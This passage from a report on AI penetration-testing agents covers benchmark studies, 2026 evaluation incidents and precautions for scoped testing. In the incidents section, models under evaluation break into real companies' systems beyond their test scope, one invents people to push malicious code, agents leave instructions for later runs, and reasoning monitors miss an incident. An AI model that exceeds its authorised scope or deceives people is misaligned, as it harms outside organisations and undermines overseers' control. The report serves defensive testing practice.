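The study's scale gives an exploit at least 6 points for difficulty if it needs a custom script or a second vulnerability. The higher-ranked version of ARTEMIS reported only two valid findings at that level, and its published score is consistent with having confirmed both without exploiting them. Three human testers exploited flaws at that level, including one who reused a login on several systems and another who found a password in a public file share. The top-ranked human reported four such flaws and must have exploited at least one, because only confirming all four would have earned less than the published score.

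The two false findings from this version are more worrying. According to their titles, one was access to a database through a file share, and the other was access to several systems with a reused login. Both sound like the second step of a chain, and ARTEMIS rated them high and critical. Two reports are too few to establish a pattern, but a customer should be especially careful to verify each step when an AI tester reports a chain.

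Lin and colleagues also observed that the best human testers were more likely to use a finding to get further, whereas ARTEMIS tended to submit it immediately. At McHire, a tester with that habit would have reported a weak password on a test restaurant and missed the applicants' records.

### Cost

The study's widely quoted figure of $18 an hour is for the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS, which ranked seventh. The version that ranked second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 the researchers give for a professional, which matches the average US salary. That version cost about $66 per valid finding over its 10 scored hours. The professionals in the study cost $290 per valid finding, but the researchers had set the professionals' fee.

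Neither figure for ARTEMIS includes supervision. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while a member of the IT department monitored the network. A company that needs the same supervision would save much less.

### What carries over to testing AI agents

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a typical penetration test lasts one to two weeks, so 10 hours may have favoured testers who find easy flaws quickly. The IT team knew about the test and approved flagged actions that the defences would normally have blocked. The study therefore did not test whether ARTEMIS could avoid detection. With ten humans and one run of each ARTEMIS version, the researchers had too few results for meaningful statistical tests. The top-ranked human had also studied the public part of the network before the 10 hours began.

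The ranking does not show how well ARTEMIS would test an AI agent. The target was a network, and none of the listed findings involves prompt injection. The rules also prohibited phishing and social engineering, which might have ruled out an email like the one in EchoLeak.

Some of ARTEMIS's strengths and weaknesses probably carry over to testing AI agents. Its ability to work in parallel would help with broad checks, such as trying each of Lilli's 200 endpoints without a login. Its difficulty with graphical interfaces would matter in an attack like EchoLeak, where the leak happened in the browser.

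### Newer models and longer attacks

The models in the ARTEMIS study are now more than a year old, and newer work measures other things. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) compares the agent CAI with human experts on 54 hacking puzzles. CAI cost $109, against $17,218 for the equivalent human labour, but did not match the humans' strategic reasoning. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that prototypes matched junior testers in 2025, but leaves open whether off-the-shelf models now beat human testers.

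The best evidence on why these agents fail comes from Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* They examined 200 failed runs from five systems. In 42% of them, the agent lacked a tool or knowledge, or misused a tool. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but planned badly or lost track. For example, it forgot a password it had found, pursued one idea for too long, or kept exploring without ever attacking. Better tools resolved 68% of failures on short web challenges, but only 21% on GOAD, a practice network where attacks take five to ten steps.

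Deng and colleagues attribute the planning failures to agents' inability to judge how hard a path is. Their own system, PentestGPT v2, calculates a difficulty for each path:

*D* = 0.3*h* + 0.3(1 − *q*) + 0.2*c* + 0.2(1 − *s*).

Here *h* is the estimated number of remaining steps relative to other paths, *q* the quality of the evidence, *c* the share of the model's context already used, and *s* the success rate so far on this path. All four range from 0 to 1. The system attacks when the path's score is below 0.3, gathers more information when it is above 0.6, and lets the model decide in between. It abandons a path whose score is still above 0.8 after three attempts.

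Suppose a path is short (*h* = 0.2) and has a confirmed vulnerability (*q* = 0.8), a quarter of the context is used, and half the attempts have worked (*s* = 0.5). Its difficulty is 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.27, so the system attacks. If more failures reduce *s* to 0.2 and context use reaches half, the difficulty rises to 0.38, and the model decides whether to continue.

The next table shows what each addition contributed when the system ran on GPT-5.2.

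| Version | XBOW challenges solved | Practice machines taken over (of 13) | GOAD machines taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent with a command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Plus prepared tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Plus difficulty estimates | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Plus memory outside the model's context | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools alone did not help on GOAD, which is consistent with the explanation that longer attacks are limited by planning ability. But the researchers were testing their own system, and the order in which they added its parts may affect how much each part seems to contribute.

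The system also entered a live hacking competition in 2025 whose solutions were not yet public. It completed 10 of 13 machines and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants, but solved neither of the two hardest machines. It gave up on an undocumented protocol on one of the practice machines after three failed attempts. The ServiceNow attack also depended on an undocumented internal route, so a tester that stops after three failures might have abandoned it too early.

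In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of PentestGPT running on Claude Opus 4.8. It took control of three practice machines in every run they counted. All three machines have public walkthroughs, so the model may have known the solutions. Adding a record of what the agent had already explored didn't affect its success, because the agent never needlessly repeated a search.

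They then ran the system three times with Claude Opus 5 on a machine that needed a longer attack. All three runs reached the limit of 60 decisions without getting in. In two of them, the agent never tried to exploit anything. It kept splitting work on the same two services into new tasks, even though it still had its earlier results.

This suggests that planning is still a problem with 2026 models, although three exploratory runs on one machine are weak evidence. Deng and colleagues found that external memory helped, which only partly conflicts with this result, because memory can help only when an agent is losing information. For a customer, a long log of exploration may mean the agent never seriously tried to attack, so the log should also show which exploits the agent attempted.

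### How EthiBench counts missed flaws

The ten professionals together found 49 different flaws on the university network, and the best of them found 13. Most flaws were found by just one or two people. Nobody knows how many flaws went undetected, so the ARTEMIS study cannot measure what share of the total anyone found.

*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EthiBench, which scores testers against an expert-prepared list of 108 flaws in three deliberately vulnerable applications. Most of the researchers work at the security company Ethiack. A language model compares each reported finding with every flaw on the list and marks all plausible matches. A program then makes as many pairs as possible from those matches without using any finding or flaw twice.

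For example, report 1 could describe flaw A or flaw B, while report 2 could describe only flaw A. If the program assigned report 1 to flaw A, report 2 would look like a duplicate, so the program assigns report 1 to flaw B and report 2 to flaw A, and counts both. On 50 findings that experts had already judged, the chosen model made about one mistake per run.

The two main measures are precision, the share of reported findings that are real, and recall, the share of known flaws that the tester found. If a tester reports 30 findings on an application with 60 known flaws, and 24 of the findings match known flaws, precision is 24/30 = 80% and recall is 24/60 = 40%. Counting only valid findings would leave out both the six false reports and the 36 missed flaws.

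Conde and colleagues tested three agents with several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. No combination found all the known flaws in a single run. Claude Code had the best overall score, with a precision of 81%. Strix, an open-source testing agent, had about 14 percentage points higher precision with the same model, but 19 points lower recall. A team with little time to check reports might prefer Strix, while one that most wants to avoid missing flaws might choose Claude Code.

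Combining three runs nearly doubled Strix's recall with Claude Sonnet, while its precision stayed relatively high. PentAGI, another open-source agent, accumulated so many false findings with the same model that its combined runs scored lower than its single-run average on a measure that gives more weight to precision. Repeated tests are therefore worth running only if the agent's false findings don't grow faster than its real ones.

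One of the three applications comes from the XBOW benchmark, and the experts listed 20 flaws in it. An agent that found only one of them, and used it to get the hidden code, would have a perfect score on XBOW but a recall of 5% on EthiBench.

The list can never be guaranteed complete, so Conde and colleagues recommend reviewing it regularly. If an agent finds a real flaw that the experts overlooked, EthiBench counts the finding as false until someone reviews it and updates the list.

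EthiBench also scores individual flaws, so it doesn't directly measure whether a tester can connect them. In AWS's example, an agent could earn credit for finding the script in the comment field and the exposed database password without noticing that one leads to the other. To measure missed attack paths, the experts would have to list each path as a separate entry and give credit only when the agent completes it.

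## Testing agents that left their scope in 2026

An AI agent that searches for attack paths may follow one into systems outside the test's scope. In the ARTEMIS study, a researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them. Several evaluations in 2026 had no such supervision, and AI agents broke into the systems of organisations unconnected to the tests.

### Three cases linked to Irregular

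Anthropic, Meta and Google all tested models with Irregular, a security firm that builds hacking exercises for AI developers. Anthropic's and Google's models faced capture-the-flag challenges, where the model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. Before releasing a model, developers use these challenges to measure how well it can attack.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the open connection. Anthropic later added that none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

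In one exercise, the invented target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

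Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations and started reviewing 141,006 runs. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The earliest of these dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts the review had missed.

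Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given the model internet access. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the other company's internal systems.

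Google's incidents happened in May, but the company confirmed them only on 18 September, after a newspaper report. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. That company also shared its name with a real one, and internet access was again open by mistake. Gemini got into systems at three companies and stopped when it recognised that they were real. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's view that its safety checks had worked as intended, so it did not need to announce the incidents. But the checks only limited the damage, since Gemini had already broken in.

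According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the instructions contained the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. Irregular had checked that the invented name was not in use, but missed a little-known domain. Irregular traces all the disclosures to a single scenario, which conflicts with Anthropic's account that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular told Sabin that it notified the affected labs in late July, which may be how Meta and Google learned of their cases. The Record notes that Irregular has not said how many incidents there were in total.

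These models already had an open internet connection, so they did not have to break out. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, an OpenAI agent reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

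| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's sustained activity, so they are not separate incidents. The runs were not fully independent either, because an agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to support its request. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

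According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. It did not specify how agents could use the internet, which AISI had opened for them to download tools. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made it look as if agents could not complete the task without leaving the scope. However, AISI saw the same behaviour in runs with the correct instructions.

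The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. This time the whole environment was simulated, so no outsider was at risk.

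OpenAI nevertheless describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation with 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour for Astra and 73 for Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that this does not show Astra respects scope in every environment. Both results can be true because a model may behave well on ordinary coding tasks and still go too far when its task is to attack. A penetration test is closer to AISI's experiment than to OpenAI's coding simulation.

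### What applies to commercial penetration tests

To measure the models' full abilities, Anthropic's tests and AISI's July runs left out the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block misuse for hacking. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the monitoring used for released versions. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

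These evaluations measure how well a model can attack invented targets. A commercial penetration test looks for weaknesses in a real application whose owner has agreed to the test. AWS requires customers of its Security Agent to prove that they control the target's web address before a test. CodeWall's agent attacked McKinsey relying only on a public disclosure policy. AISI's 8% therefore doesn't estimate how often agents leave their scope in commercial tests. It isn't typical of all model evaluations either, since an initial scan by the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during METR's own evaluations.

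Commercial tests still cannot rely on the model's safeguards, because a filter that blocks every attack also blocks the test. Claude Code refused the task in the ARTEMIS study for this reason. A vendor needs a model that will attack, so something outside the model has to keep the attack within scope. The agent also reads pages and error messages that someone else may control. In *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026) warn that manipulated input could make a testing agent attack unintended targets, and that safeguards designed for chatbots do not suit these agents.

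A model's own judgement does not reliably keep it within scope. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, but in September it concluded that its models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its attack with clearer signs that the internet was real, it continued until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself kept attacking in most repeat runs.

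A written scope still helps. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* tells customers to list the endpoints, tools and data stores in scope, and any explicit exclusions, before each test. In a later Anthropic test, clear rules reduced attempts to leave the permitted environment, but the company still recommends technical limits on access (Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026)).

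When an AI agent tests an application that contains another AI agent, the limits on the test have to cover both, because either can cause harm. If an AI tester submits a malicious ticket to the furniture shop, a network block can confine the tester to the ticket form, but the shop's agent may still send a real customer's address through the shop's own mail server.

### Six precautions and the failures they address

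A *separate environment* keeps the tested agent from harming real customers because, as AWS points out, an agent's tool calls during a test have real effects. A copy of the furniture shop would have invented customers, a mail server that stores messages without delivering them, and its own tools, memory and permissions. Irregular now plans to recheck invented company names before each run, since new domains keep appearing. Web addresses ending in ".test" are safer because nobody can register them, although an agent that searches for the company's name could still find a real company with the same name.

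*Dedicated, short-lived credentials* guard against keys that work outside the test or after it ends. A test password can end up in logs and reports that other people may read. AWS recommends storing such credentials in a vault and changing them after each round of tests. If they work only on the copy, an agent that reaches the live system by mistake cannot use them to log in. They don't stop an agent from using other people's credentials that it finds, which is how Gemini got into two of the three companies.

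Network limits enforced outside the agent would have prevented the Irregular cases, where the prompt said there was no internet access but the network allowed it. A firewall that neither agent can change should allow connections only to approved addresses. Before the test, someone should try to reach an outside address from each machine the agents will use and confirm that the attempt fails. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand could have revealed the problem sooner.

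The list of approved addresses can also allow too much, as it did in EchoLeak. AISI's agents needed to download tools, and GitHub is a common source. A rule that allowed GitHub for downloads could also have let the agent submit its malicious code there. The tester can avoid this by installing the tools beforehand or providing local copies that agents can download but not change.

*Resetting the agent's memory* keeps text planted in one test from influencing the next. According to AWS, the text could also affect real users if the test agent shares its memory with the live agent. The reset has to cover every place where agents can leave information. AISI's agents, for example, passed instructions to one another through a public website. A test of poisoned memory has to finish before the reset.

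*Logging* addresses the long delays before anyone noticed the incidents. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that the logs of a hacking exercise are full of suspicious activity anyway. An alarm for any connection to an unapproved address avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on whether an action looks hostile. The log should come from the network and the tools as well as the model. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

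AWS stores its test logs in the customer's account and advises customers to review them after each test for actions outside the scope. That review comes too late to prevent harm, so someone also needs to receive the alarm while the test is running.

The last precaution is a *stop procedure*, because a test can continue after people discover that something is wrong. AISI ended all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AWS customers can follow the log in real time and stop a test. But AWS says a test may take 16 hours or more, and Anthropic's runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. A problem may occur when nobody is at work, so a connection to an unapproved address should stop the test automatically. Stopping should also cancel the test credentials and any emails or payments the tested agent has queued.

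The agent itself needs a way to end the test. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target, which made the task impossible. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model tried to exit eight times, failed, and then looked for other ways to complete the task. If it could have reported that the target was broken, the run might have ended before it attacked a third party.

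### What an isolated copy can hide

These precautions make a test safer, but they can remove the conditions that an attack path needs. AWS asks for a test environment that is similar enough to production to produce valid findings and separate enough that attacks cannot reach real resources. These two aims conflict most when a path depends on old data, broad permissions or connections to other systems. The table shows how testing a copy of production could have hidden the paths in earlier examples.

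| Case | What the path needed | How a copy could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| McHire | A test account that nobody had used since 2019 | A fresh installation would not contain the account |
| ServiceNow | An active agent that could write to any table | The agent might be inactive on the copy |
| EchoLeak | A trusted Microsoft service that contacted outside servers | A block on outgoing traffic would stop the last step |
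| Furniture shop | An agent credential that could read every order | The test credential might read only the test customer's orders |

Differences between the copy and the live system affect long paths more than single flaws. Suppose the copy reproduces any given condition with a probability of 95%, and the conditions are independent. A flaw that needs one condition exists on the copy 95% of the time. A path that needs six exists there only

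0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

of the time, so the copy would hide about a quarter of such paths even from a perfect tester. A team that tests a simplified copy could therefore get good results for single flaws and still miss many of the multi-step attacks it wanted to find.

Irregular and AISI both defend internet access by arguing that real attackers have it. This argument is stronger for a model evaluation, which measures the attacker's ability, than for a commercial test, which needs a realistic target. The tester can often work from downloaded tools and a local copy of a vulnerability database, but the application needs realistic roles, agents and connections, or the test will examine something different from what customers use.

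The owner can keep much of this realism by building the copy from the live system's configuration, including old accounts, active agents, permission settings and lists of trusted domains, with new passwords for every account and service. Invented records should replace the real ones but keep the same relationships, such as which customer placed which order. Copying the real records would preserve more detail, but a successful attack on the copy would then expose real people's data.

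Stand-ins for outside services need to imitate the behaviour an attack would use. In the EchoLeak example, a stand-in for the Microsoft service would have to fetch any address it receives, and the firewall would have to let the stand-in contact one server that the tester controls. If the stand-in returned a fixed image instead, the attack would fail in the test even though it would work against the real service.

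Some differences between the copy and the live system will remain, and the test report should list them as untested. The owner can compare the accounts, permissions and connections on the two systems without running any attacks. If the copy lacked an agent that is active in production, for example, the team can add it and repeat the relevant test. AWS recommends running penetration tests only before production. If one connection exists only on the live system, the owner could make an exception for a single harmless request between two test identities, while someone watches, ready to stop it.
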